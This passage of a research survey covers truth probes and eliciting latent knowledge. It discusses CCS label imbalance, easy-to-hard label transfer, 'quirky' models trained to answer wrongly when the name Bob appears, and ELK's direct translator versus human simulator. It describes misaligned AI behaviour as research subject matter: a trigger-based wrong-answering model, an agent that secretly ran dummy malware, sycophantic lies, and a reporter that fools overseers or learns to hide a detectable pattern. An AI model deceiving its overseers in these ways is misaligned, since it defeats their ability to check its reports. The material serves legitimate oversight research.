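Balancing the training set is the least obvious way these experiments use labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues trained CCS on questions split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, which requires knowing the answers. The balance matters because CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" completions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" completions. If most of the "Yes" completions are true,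 their average contains part of the truth signal, and subtracting it removes that part.

Suppose true statements lie on average at +1 along the truth direction and false ones at −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the questions are balanced, the "yes" halves and the "no" halves of the pairs each average zero, so centering changes nothing. If 90% of the questions have the answer "yes", centering moves the two halves of those pairs to +0.2 and −0.2, and the halves of the other pairs to −1.8 and +1.8. A probe along exactly the right direction then answers 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for a balanced set. It also has a high loss, because 90% of the pairs now lie near its boundary, so CCS may select another direction.

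CCS tolerated more imbalance on real data. Its performance fell considerably once the class split reached 20 to 80 on movie reviews and 10 to 90 on a dataset of logical inferences. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The methods did poorly even on a balanced set, partly because they picked up features such as length, and they often did worse when 99% or all of the sequences were safe.

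Many uses of a truth probe would involve such lopsided questions, for example whether a proposed plan is dangerous. If one plan in 100 is dangerous, finding 50 for a balanced set of 100 would take about 5,000 labels, far more than the table lists for any method. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as the model's own answers, to balance the set roughly. Negating a random half of the questions would also balance it, because "yes" would then be the right answer about half the time, however lopsided the original questions were. But small models often represent truth differently in negated sentences, and a probe trained on the mixture could learn to detect negation instead of truth.

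## Experiments that label easy statements and test on hard ones

People can label easy statements with little effort and few mistakes, but they need a truth probe most for statements they cannot judge. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on labeled easy statements and relying on the result for hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists it as one of two ways to train an AI system on work that people cannot grade reliably. The other is to break the work into parts that they can grade.

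Labels on easy statements cannot separate candidate directions that agree on every easy statement, so theory does not guarantee that a direction picked with them will work on hard statements. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, easy labels were nearly as useful as hard ones on exam questions, and they helped find the right answers inside models trained to answer wrongly. Experiments from 2026 gave much worse results when the hard statements had a prominent feature that the easy ones lacked.

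### Easy and hard exam questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted the questions in four public datasets by difficulty, using measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. The datasets were ARC (school science), MMLU (high school and college science and mathematics), StrategyQA (trivia that combines several facts) and GSM8K (mathematics word problems).

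They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions in three conditions: with no labels, with labeled easy questions, and with the same number of labeled hard questions. The "supervision gap recovered" is

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly with no labels, 60% with labels on hard questions and 58% with labels on easy ones, the easy labels recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

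In the main experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was given eight or ten labeled examples in its prompt. Easy examples recovered between 72% and 100% of the gap, depending on the dataset and the measure of difficulty. The estimate is precise for school science sorted by grade (96% ± 10 points) but imprecise elsewhere. It was 97% ± 59 points for MMLU and 72% ± 93 points for StrategyQA, so the StrategyQA result is compatible with no benefit.

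The gap was often narrow. On MMLU questions of all difficulties, ten labeled examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that part of such a gain may come from seeing the format. Hase and colleagues checked for this by prompting with trivially simple questions in the same format. In three of four comparisons, these prompts did worse than the best ordinary prompt, so the content of the labeled questions also mattered.

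Easy labels helped less as the difference in difficulty between the labeled and test questions grew. For college science questions, 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%. The share recovered did not depend much on model size.

Hase and colleagues suggest that labeled examples lead the model to answer from an internal representation of truth, which would be the same for easy and hard questions. A representation of what educated people believe would explain the results equally well, and this ambiguity also arises with other answer keys. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in training.

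### When a hard label is worth its cost

Hard questions cost more to label than easy ones, and their labels contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 to 320 labeled questions and assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label. For the same money, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Training on easy questions also did better on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

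Hard labels would become the better purchase once the accuracy gap between two candidates is about 1.9 times as wide on hard statements as on easy ones. This follows from the formula for choosing among imperfect candidates. Random errors in a share p of the labels multiply the measured gap by 1 − 2p, and the number of labels needed grows as one over the square of the measured gap. With errors in 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard ones, the factors are 0.8 and 0.6. If the true gap is the same on easy and hard statements, choosing takes 1.8 times as many hard labels, at 3.6 times the cost. If the candidates are equally accurate on easy statements, easy labels cannot help choose between them.

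Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a related tradeoff between the number of labels and their accuracy. They priced accurate labels at $1 each and weak labels, produced by a much smaller model, at $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the weak labels first, then on the accurate ones. With a budget of $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. At about $256, the best mix was roughly nine weak labels for each accurate one. From about $1,000 upward, it was best to spend nearly everything on accurate labels.

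They also tried choosing which statements to label accurately. After training on the weak labels, they picked the ones the model gave a probability closest to 0.5. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257, and made no difference with smaller or larger budgets. The method finds statements that one classifier is unsure about, so the small gain does not settle how useful labels on contested statements would be.

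Results depended more on the model than on the method. On MMLU, even 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3-8B's knowledge, while 10 were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% accuracy.

### Models trained to answer one character wrongly

On ordinary exam questions, a model has no reason to give an answer that it represents as false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such a reason in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a fixed wrong rule when it contains Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he calls a city the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city.

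Each dataset had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the numbers or the obscurity of the city. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, with up to 4,000 labels, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, where the model's own answers follow the wrong rule.

The best probe was a logistic regression that took both halves of a contrast pair as input, with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one fitted to correct labels on Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the training and test questions covered all levels of difficulty, it recovered 89%. Performance varied by subject, and no method recovered half of the difference on a set of science exam questions.

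Easy labels could rule out Bob's rule, because it gives wrong answers to many of Alice's easy questions. They could not show whether a probe was tracking the truth or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are the same with Alice. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers still tracked the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues separated the two by choosing the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance on the training task was at least 95% of the best layer's. This method needs no labels on Bob's questions, but it might not work if something other than the truth also fits the easy labels and appears in earlier layers.

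The label-free methods did worse when they trained on the hard questions too. CCS recovered 54% of the difference when it trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's. A method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the two halves of the pairs differ most, fell from 54% to 36%. The label-free methods were also more sensitive to wording. When the questions for Mistral 7B were phrased in at least ten ways, CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while the best labeled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

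Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags questions on which the model may be answering differently than it does on easy ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on a new question were from the usual pattern. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A researcher could use it to decide which hard statements need labels.

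Quirky models are artificial. A single name in the prompt triggers the wrong answers, and the model is truthful on the questions that have labels. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use the same process for every question, one that departs from the truth only where nobody can check. The detector would then have no anomaly to detect.

### Number comparisons as the only labels

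Canavan and colleagues designed harder tests, in which the labeled statements had little in common with the statements of interest. The easy set contained labeled statements that one number is larger than another, and the hard sets had no labels. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, without any training as chat assistants. The easy-label probe learned only from the number comparisons. Adding other simple true-or-false datasets made little difference in early tests. Canavan and colleagues compared this probe with CCS, PCA, random probes, several ways of prompting, and two hybrids that used both the easy and hard sets.

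The mathematics problems came from GSM8K. Each prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem and asked whether the claim that the first was better is true. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three cues to a randomly chosen solution:

| Cue | What changed | Typical loss of accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | the prompt mentions a professor who agrees with that solution | more than 10 points |
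| Punctuation | extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | under 5 points |
| Tense | past or future tense instead of present | under 2 points |

All three cues were equally uninformative about which solution was correct, so the differences must come from how strongly the model represents each one. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents agreement most strongly.

The cues in the next two tests occurred naturally. LIAR is a set of political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In the version Canavan and colleagues used, a claim's accuracy was unrelated to whether it was left-wing or right-wing. With a prompt about which claims were left-wing, every method mostly classified the claims correctly. With a prompt about which were factually correct, nearly every method, including the easy-label probe, still sorted them mainly by political leaning. The exceptions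 were combinations of many PCA directions.

On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Most methods, including the easy-label probe, gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Only a prompting method that reuses the model's own predictions as examples avoided this. The wording of the question therefore had little effect on which feature a probe detected.

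Easy labels worked best on the shell-command test. Canavan and colleagues used 3,438 sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run while doing computing tasks. In about a third of them, the agent had secretly downloaded and run dummy malware. The prompt described the task and asked whether the commands were suspicious. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on number comparisons ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 on a balanced set with the same model. The number-comparison probe had the same training labels in both models, so the difference came from the models, not the number of labels.

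An AUROC of 0.87 would still produce many false alarms where attacks are rare. If the scores of malicious and safe sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 80% of the malicious ones also flags about 23% of the safe ones. If one sequence in 100 is malicious, that is about 28 false alarms for each attack caught.

Training on easy labels has the advantage that the balance of the hard set cannot affect it. When 99% or all of the unlabeled command sequences were safe, no other method without hard labels exceeded 0.75. On GSM8K, imbalance did less harm than expected. CCS and PCA did at least as well as on a balanced set when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, because centering should remove the truth signal in both cases.

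The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. The opinions have no agreed truth value, so a good probe should give them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in all scores that came from variation among the mathematics scores. This share approaches 100% when the opinions all get about the same middling score, and is 50% when the two groups' scores are equally spread out. No method without hard labels reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two groups have the same average score, a share below 60% means that the variance of the opinion scores is more than two thirds that of the mathematics scores.

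In their summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. Some label-free methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and the prompting method that reuses its own predictions ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. The easy set did not help with this problem, because every number comparison is clearly true or clearly false, so a probe gets no training on statements that are neither.

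### Two ways to combine easy labels with unlabeled hard statements

Both hybrids try to use the hard set to find prominent features and the easy labels to discard the wrong ones. One hybrid trains a single probe on two penalties at once:

L = (CCS loss on the hard statements) + λ · (labeled loss on the easy statements)

λ sets the balance between the two terms. The labeled term penalizes the probe for errors on number comparisons. A direction that tracks political leaning and also ranks numbers correctly would satisfy both terms.

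The other hybrid starts from 128 or 256 finished directions, which are either random or the leading PCA directions of the hard set. Each direction gets a weight in proportion to

e^((A − 0.5)/0.1)

where A is its AUROC on the number comparisons. The final score of a statement is the weighted sum of its scores along all the directions. The labels therefore blend the candidates instead of picking one. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one at chance. If the other 127 directions are all at chance, however, they still hold 70% of the total weight.

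Canavan and colleagues report success on LIAR for PCA combinations as a group, which includes a version with no easy labels. That version gives each direction a weight of +1 or −1, depending on whether it agrees with the running total on most statements. Combining many directions may therefore have helped more than the labels did. Easy labels should still help on LIAR, because a direction for political leaning would be near chance on number comparisons and get little weight.

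The same approach failed on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and opinions, the version with easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions poorly. Rescaling the directions so their scores had equal variance, which kept a few wide-ranging directions from dominating the sum, made results worse on the problems with the professor. Another method for suppressing irrelevant features, which groups similar pairs of activations and centers each group separately, did not appreciably improve results.

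With the 70-billion-parameter model, when nearly all the shell commands were safe, both hybrids did worse than the easy-label probe alone, scoring at most 0.75 against 0.87. Unlabeled hard statements had also hurt CCS and PCA on the quirky models. If the most prominent feature of the hard set is something other than truth, adding the set to training can pull a good probe toward that feature.

### Why easy labels worked in some tests and failed in others

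The rival features differed in how prominent they were and in whether they varied among the labeled statements.

| Hard statements | Rival feature | Did the rival conflict with truth among the easy labels? | What the easy-label probe tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's hard questions | Bob's wrong rule | yes, on many questions | mostly truth |
| Bob's hard questions | the model's next answer | no | truth in middle layers, sometimes the answer in later ones |
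| Political claims | political leaning | no, it was absent | mostly the rival |
| News comments | toxicity | no, it was absent | the rival about as much or more |

A small calculation shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose a probe fitted to number comparisons gives a weight of 1 to truth and, by accident, 0.3 to political leaning. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so the probe still classifies them perfectly. Suppose also that leaning varies five times as widely as truth in the activations for political claims. The probe's score for each claim is then ±1 from truth plus ±1.5 from leaning, so leaning decides every answer. Labeling more number comparisons would not correct the 0.3 weight, because the weight has no effect on their scores.

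Labels rule out a rival candidate much more easily if it varies on the easy statements. If a professor endorsed a random answer to each number comparison, a candidate that tracked only the professor would match five labels by chance 3% of the time. For political claims, the equivalent would be easy statements that favor the left or the right, with some true and some false on each side. Someone has to think of the rival first and write easy statements in which it conflicts with truth. Canavan and colleagues did not test such statements.

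Ying and colleagues provide some evidence that such a set would help. Their probes failed to detect sycophantic lies when trained on ordinary statements, but detected them when trained on all domains together. The probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter base Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat training apparently moves the representation of sycophantic lies further from that of other falsehoods. Canavan and colleagues used only base models, so easy labels might do even worse against the professor in a chat model.

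The result on shell commands shows that an easy set without the rival can still work. Canavan and colleagues report that length misled the label-free methods on these commands. The number comparisons gave no obvious way to rule out length, yet the larger model's easy-label probe scored 0.87. The model may have represented suspicious behavior strongly enough to outweigh length.

The quirky models are also hard to compare with the later tests, because Mallen and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of question with up to 4,000 labels, while Canavan and colleagues moved from arithmetic to politics and computing. Nobody has varied the rival's prominence separately from its presence in the easy set while holding everything else fixed.

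### Statements that take more steps to check

Probes trained on easy labels can also fail when hard statements require more computation, even if no property other than truth obviously fits the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on question answering, and Canavan and colleagues cite it as a hopeful result. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, those probes transferred less well to exam and trivia questions than to negated and combined statements. The questions differ from simple facts in subject, clarity and difficulty, so the cause of the weaker transfer was uncertain.

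*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies difficulty by adding steps to statements about the same subject. The simplest statements say that a city is in a particular country. Harder ones negate such a fact, join two facts with "and", or count cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. A separate series uses equations with one, two or three operations. The main results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

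Probes trained on single facts worked on negated and joined facts in the model's later layers, but their performance dropped sharply on lists of five cities. Training on counts over two cities did not help, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on five-city lists. With two cities, the model can check each city separately instead of counting, but this shortcut fails on longer lists. The failure began at lists of three cities.

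The same pattern held for equations. Probes trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse again on three, and probes trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three. Probes transferred better to easier statements. At one of the later layers, a probe trained on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and close to 1.0 when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Asking this question helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts, but not from easy statements to harder ones.

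On the five-city lists, the activations contained a usable truth direction that training on easy statements did not find, so it would be worth labeling hard ones. But on three-step equations, even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59 with one version of the prompt. The model had probably not worked out the answer by the end of the statement, in which case no choice of labels could have produced a good probe.

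These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the decline. Hase and colleagues found much better transfer from easy to hard questions, but they used a 70-billion-parameter model and let it write out its reasoning on the multi-step datasets. A probe that reads one token can only work if the model has already computed the answer by that token.

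## The argument that labels cannot separate truth from human belief

As with the benchmark answer keys, labels that record what people believe fit a human-belief direction at least as well as they fit the truth direction, no matter how many labels there are. Well-chosen easy statements could show that a probe tracks political leaning, but nobody can knowingly write a true statement that everyone believes is false. Some researchers have replied that the final choice between the two directions needs no labels, or that ordinary training will tend to choose correctly. Both replies depend on how models represent truth on questions beyond human knowledge, which nobody has yet been able to check.

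### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. A prediction model takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then pick actions whose predicted footage looks good. In some cases a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake image of it in front of the camera. The model must have inferred the theft to predict the footage, but the footage looks fine.

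An obvious remedy is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the model's internal state. People label only the scenes they can judge with confidence, and at least two reporters would fit those labels perfectly. A direct translator finds the part of the model's state that represents the diamond's location and reports that location. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage and answers with what a person would conclude from watching it.

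| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | no | no | no |
| The thief takes it behind a fake image | no | yes | yes, wrongly |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene that people label correctly, so no number of correct labels can separate them. Training might still produce the direct translator, because any training method is more likely to produce some rules than others that fit the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that training could produce the human simulator but not how often it would. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

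Unlike a reporter, a linear probe can only read off what the model already represents. It can't work out what a person would conclude, so the argument applies to truth probes only if the model has a human-belief direction. A model trained on human writing probably does, since knowing what people believe helps to predict what they write. Christiano and colleagues discuss this case only in an appendix, because they thought a reporter that does its own modeling of people was the harder problem.

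It is less certain that the model also has a truth direction separate from human belief. Burns guessed in 2022 that the language models of the time represented roughly what a human would call true, and nothing beyond that. A critic argued that a model trained only to predict text contains nothing but simulations of people. Someone else answered with a story in which a mother bakes cookies, the father secretly eats them all, and the children go to the kitchen expecting to find some. To predict the next sentence, a model must represent both that the cookies are gone and that the children believe they are there. This explains why a model would separate facts from one character's beliefs. But the author of the story knows that the cookies are gone, so the example doesn't show that a model separates facts from what every human believes. If a model doesn't do that, it has no separate truth direction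 for labels to find.

### When the labels contain human mistakes

When labels repeat people's mistakes, human belief fits them better than truth does, rather than equally well. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labels, 200 of them on statements that people are wrong about. Checkers find and correct 40 of those labels, which leaves 160 that match human belief instead of the truth.

| Labels | Number | Truth direction matches | Human-belief direction matches |
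|---|---|---|---|
| People are right | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| People are wrong, label corrected | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| People are wrong, label not corrected | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,840 (98.4%) | 9,960 (99.6%) |

More labels of this kind only make the wrong choice more likely. By the formula for imperfect candidates, about 850 random labels give a 95% chance of choosing the human-belief direction. The checkers would have to correct more than half of the mistakes before the truth direction matched more labels than the human-belief direction. Discarding the 40 suspect labels would be worse than correcting them, because the human-belief direction would then match every remaining label.

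A prior preference for the truth direction can outweigh only a few mistaken labels. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the truth direction and assumes that each label has a 2% chance of being wrong at random. Each contested label that favors human belief then shifts the odds toward human belief by a factor of 0.98/0.02 = 49. Four more labels for human belief than for truth are enough to overturn the prior, and in the example human belief gains that lead after about 330 labels.

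With such a prior, a small set of labels can be safer than a large one. If 1,023 other candidates each disagree with the truth on a fifth of statements, 50 random labels are enough to eliminate them, and those 50 will include only about one statement on which people are wrong. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if a method needs only 10,000 examples to learn the honest reporter, it can still work if the error rate is well below one in 10,000.

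They suggest several ways to reduce the errors. Training could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better. A second AI system could point out how a labeler might be mistaken, so that the labeler can leave doubtful cases unlabeled. Researchers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and check or discard them. Finding these labels is easy with two finished probes, because they are the labels on contested statements. In the example, checkers would need to study 200 labels instead of 10,000. Removing every mistake would only restore the tie between the probes.

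Models sometimes avoid mistakes in the answers they are trained on. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks learn simple rules first, and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoids some of the weaker model's errors. But they expect systematic errors to persist, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can reproduce many of them at once.

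One experiment tested feedback that barely distinguishes truth from agreement. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting it, so if the amounts were evenly spread, both responses earned the same on average. The model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% after it. Its existing tendency to agree determined the result, even though the sums were easy. When each training prompt also described how lenient the evaluator was, and the test prompt described a strict one, the rate fell to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine runs kept the original tendency.

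### Burns's confidence test

Suppose that the search for consistent features has left two candidates, what a human would say and what the model believes. Burns hoped to choose between them without any label, by testing both on questions that the model can answer and people cannot. The human-belief direction should give probabilities near 0.5, and the model-belief direction should give probabilities near 0 or 1. The researcher only has to know that people cannot answer the questions, not the answers themselves.

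A critic objected that the simulated human might be confident and wrong, particularly when people think they have seen all the evidence. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion, and the critic agreed that this might work. But people who don't know an answer don't always think both answers are equally likely. A biologist who knows nothing about two proteins may still be fairly sure that they don't bind to each other, because most pairs don't. The human-belief direction would then give a confident prediction on almost every such question. A better question is which of two similar proteins binds more strongly to a third, because someone who doesn't know has no reason to prefer either answer.

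Confidence is also an unreliable sign of knowledge. Canavan and colleagues found that probes and prompting methods were often at least as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. The model's own belief could also fail the test, because Burns worried that a model might know something without working out whether a given sentence about it is true. Both candidates would then stay near 0.5, and the test could not distinguish between them.

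The test doesn't rule out a rival that is confident where most people are unsure. An astrologer has definite opinions about next year, so a direction that tracks an astrologer's beliefs would pass. Burns considered one such rival, a deceptive AI system that the model simulates. He suggested that this system has to be deliberate about lying, so the model's representation of it should contain signs of when it lies. Those signs should make the disagreements between the two candidates easier to predict from that representation than from the one behind the honest answers.

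The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a human simulator could learn to sound certain. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then reporting it as fact. Its answers would be definite but no better than guesses. This is a danger when training rewards definite answers, as the confidence term in CCS does, so Burns's test is safer on questions the probes did not see in training.

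Nobody appears to have published the test on questions beyond human knowledge, where the result would be hard to confirm. Researchers could try a smaller version with current models by finding a direction for what young children believe, then checking whether its outputs move toward 0.5 on questions that adults can answer and children can't.

### Christiano's reply about simplicity

Christiano, replying to Burns, said that the main question was how simply a model represents truth, not whether a method uses labels. If a linear probe can read the truth from the activations, reporting it is a much simpler rule than working out what would look true to a person. Ordinary training on labels, with a penalty for complexity (regularization), should find that simpler rule. Label-free methods mostly depend on the same assumption that truth is simply represented. He thought it more likely than not that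 truth would remain simple to read for some time after models pass human ability, but he had no clear picture of why a model would have simple representations of claims that humans don't understand.

This reply works well against a human simulator that has to do its own reasoning. It is less convincing when the model already represents human belief, because a linear probe needs only one weight per activation to read either truth or human belief. The usual penalty is on the size of the probe's weights, and it favors whichever feature varies more widely.

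Suppose truth appears in the activations as +a or −a, and human belief as +b or −b, and that the two have the same sign on every labeled statement. The probe with the smallest weights that gives each labeled statement a score of +1 or −1 uses a weight of a/(a² + b²) on truth and b/(a² + b²) on human belief. On a contested statement, its score in favor of truth is

(a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

If truth varies twice as widely as human belief, the score is 0.6 and the probe gives the true answer, while the reverse ratio gives a score of −0.6 and the human answer. More labels on statements where truth and human belief agree would not change either result. Christiano's question about simplicity then becomes one about which feature varies more widely, and the answer could differ between models.

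Christiano and colleagues described how a preference for simplicity could select the wrong reporter. A human simulator's complexity depends on how people reason, so it stays the same as the AI system improves, but a direct translator can become more complex as the model's picture of the world moves away from the human one. If the model represents a room as atoms or fields, the translator may need a long computation to count the people in it. Eventually, the human simulator could be simpler. Similarly, a model might represent human belief along a straight line but the truth about hard questions in a more complicated way, in which case a linear probe would find only human belief.

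Christiano also said that label-free methods are mostly useful for validation. Training with labels should make a method more likely to work, but a method that performs well only with labels has probably overfitted to them. A direction found without labels that then matches nearly all of a labeled set is better evidence that the method works. Christiano was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or the reverse. Burns basically agreed that label-free methods help mostly with validation, but doubted that checking a labeled probe for consistency would add much. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem supports that doubt, because every yes-no feature can be perfectly consistent.

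Validation labels, like training labels, cannot separate truth from human belief. If a direction matches the labels on all 149 randomly chosen statements, and those labels are correct, then with 95% confidence it is right on at least 98% of similar statements. A probe that tracks a character's random opinions would fail this check almost at once. But with the label mistakes in the worked example, the human-belief direction would match all 149 labels 55% of the time, and the truth direction only 9% of the time.

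### Whether more structure could break the tie

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect future label-free methods as well. Powerful models can probably simulate the beliefs of other agents, and such beliefs naturally satisfy the consistency rules that are meant to pick out knowledge, so adding more rules might not help. They also compared the predictions of CCS with those of PCA, which ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They take this as a hint that methods with different motivations may still find the same features. They proved their result about CCS, but their expectation about future methods is a reasoned guess.

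The theory also leaves open the choice of prompt. On TruthfulQA, the label-free methods did better when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally. The methods give no reason to prefer that prompt, and its advantage was only clear from checking against known answers.

Stricter logical rules might separate truth from human belief. A commenter on Burns's proposal suggested checking whether a candidate that accepts "P" and "if P then Q" also accepts "Q". The commenter reasoned that a highly capable model would keep its own beliefs more coherent than those of a simulated character. This test has some chance of working because people hold contradictory beliefs, but it could fail if the model simulates a very consistent person.

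Christiano and colleagues considered using the order of the model's computation to separate truth from human belief. A thief's actions determine what the camera will show, so the model may compute the theft before the footage, and training could favor reporters that read earlier parts of the computation. Mallen and colleagues' similar rule of choosing the earliest informative layer helped to separate the truth from the model's next answer. But Christiano and colleagues also found a case where the idea fails. In it, a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, the model can predict that people will think the diamond is safe, before it is settled whether the diamond will be stolen. A probe on an early layer could then find human belief before the truth.

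Another of their tests looks for unexplained correlations between answers. Suppose a sequence of actions tampers with the camera 49% of the time and really stops the thief 1% of the time, so the diamond appears safe in about half of cases. The model's estimates match these rates, but people consider the two explanations equally likely. Whenever the diamond appears safe, the human simulator gives each explanation a 50% chance, so on average it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the thief was stopped. It reports both together in only 0.5% of cases, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide in 6% of cases. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and both together in 0.5% of cases, as independence predicts. Researchers could look for the human simulator's unexplained correlation without knowing what happened in any single case.

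A flexible reporter could learn to hide the pattern if training penalized it, so Christiano and colleagues don't consider the test a solution. A probe that has finished training can't adapt this way, so structural tests may work better for choosing among a fixed list of candidate directions than as part of the training loss, provided researchers don't keep generating candidates until one passes.

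Another commenter on Burns's proposal suggested not choosing among the candidates. A system could instead treat an input as bad if any prominent, consistent candidate puts it in a different class from obviously good inputs. If the truth direction is among the candidates, the system would catch every input the model knows to be bad, but it would also reject some good ones. With 20 candidates that each wrongly flag 5% of good inputs, independently of one another, it would reject 64% of them. The list also has to exclude obscure candidates, because by Farquhar and colleagues' theorem, every input is flagged by some consistent feature.

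## Where labels that contradict human belief could come from

A label can contradict what most people believe, or what the experts believed when the model's training data ended, but not what everyone believes. Many labels contradict poorly informed people, but few contradict the experts. Between May and October 2026, mathematics and computer science supplied about five independent labels of the second kind, which help only if the model already represents the right answer.

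### People who know less than others

TruthfulQA includes questions about common misconceptions, so it can supply labels that contradict popular belief. One question, which Wen and colleagues give as an example, asks for cities that get less rain than Boston. Weather records give the answer, whatever most people assume. If a direction for popular belief gives the wrong answer on half of the items, it has a 3% chance of matching the labels of five items chosen at random, and the dataset has several hundred questions to choose from.

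A set of labels made up only of misconceptions can't separate truth from expert belief. It also can't separate truth from the reverse of popular belief, because a direction that contradicts the public on everything matches the labels wherever the public is wrong. Adding a few ordinary facts rules out this reversed direction. A direction that follows popular belief except on claims that writers often debunk is harder to rule out. Language models may well represent such a direction, since their training data contains a great deal of debunking, and it would fail on any popular error that nobody has exposed yet.

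Professional exams supply thousands of questions that experts can answer but ordinary labelers can't. The labelers have no opinion on most of these questions, so a direction that tracks what they would conclude does little better than guessing, and a few labels are enough to rule it out. Like TruthfulQA, exams can't rule out a direction that tracks what experts believe.

Exams may be more useful for testing the method on questions whose answers are known. Researchers could let non-experts stand in for all of humanity, have them label only what they can judge, and use those labels to choose a direction. Comparing the direction with the experts' answers would then show whether it tracks truth or the non-experts' beliefs. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on questions that no one can answer. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the experts' answers appear in textbooks the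 model was trained on.

### Records and later events

Some labels come from a record that the people judging never see. In the author-gender task, where the model was right on about 80% of pairs and human readers on 60%, the labels came from what the bloggers had stated about themselves. Suppose one direction reproduces the readers' guesses, another reproduces the model's best judgment, and their mistakes are independent. The two directions then disagree on 44% of pairs. About 29 labels on those pairs, or 66 on randomly chosen pairs, are enough to choose the better direction, according to the formula for imperfect candidates.

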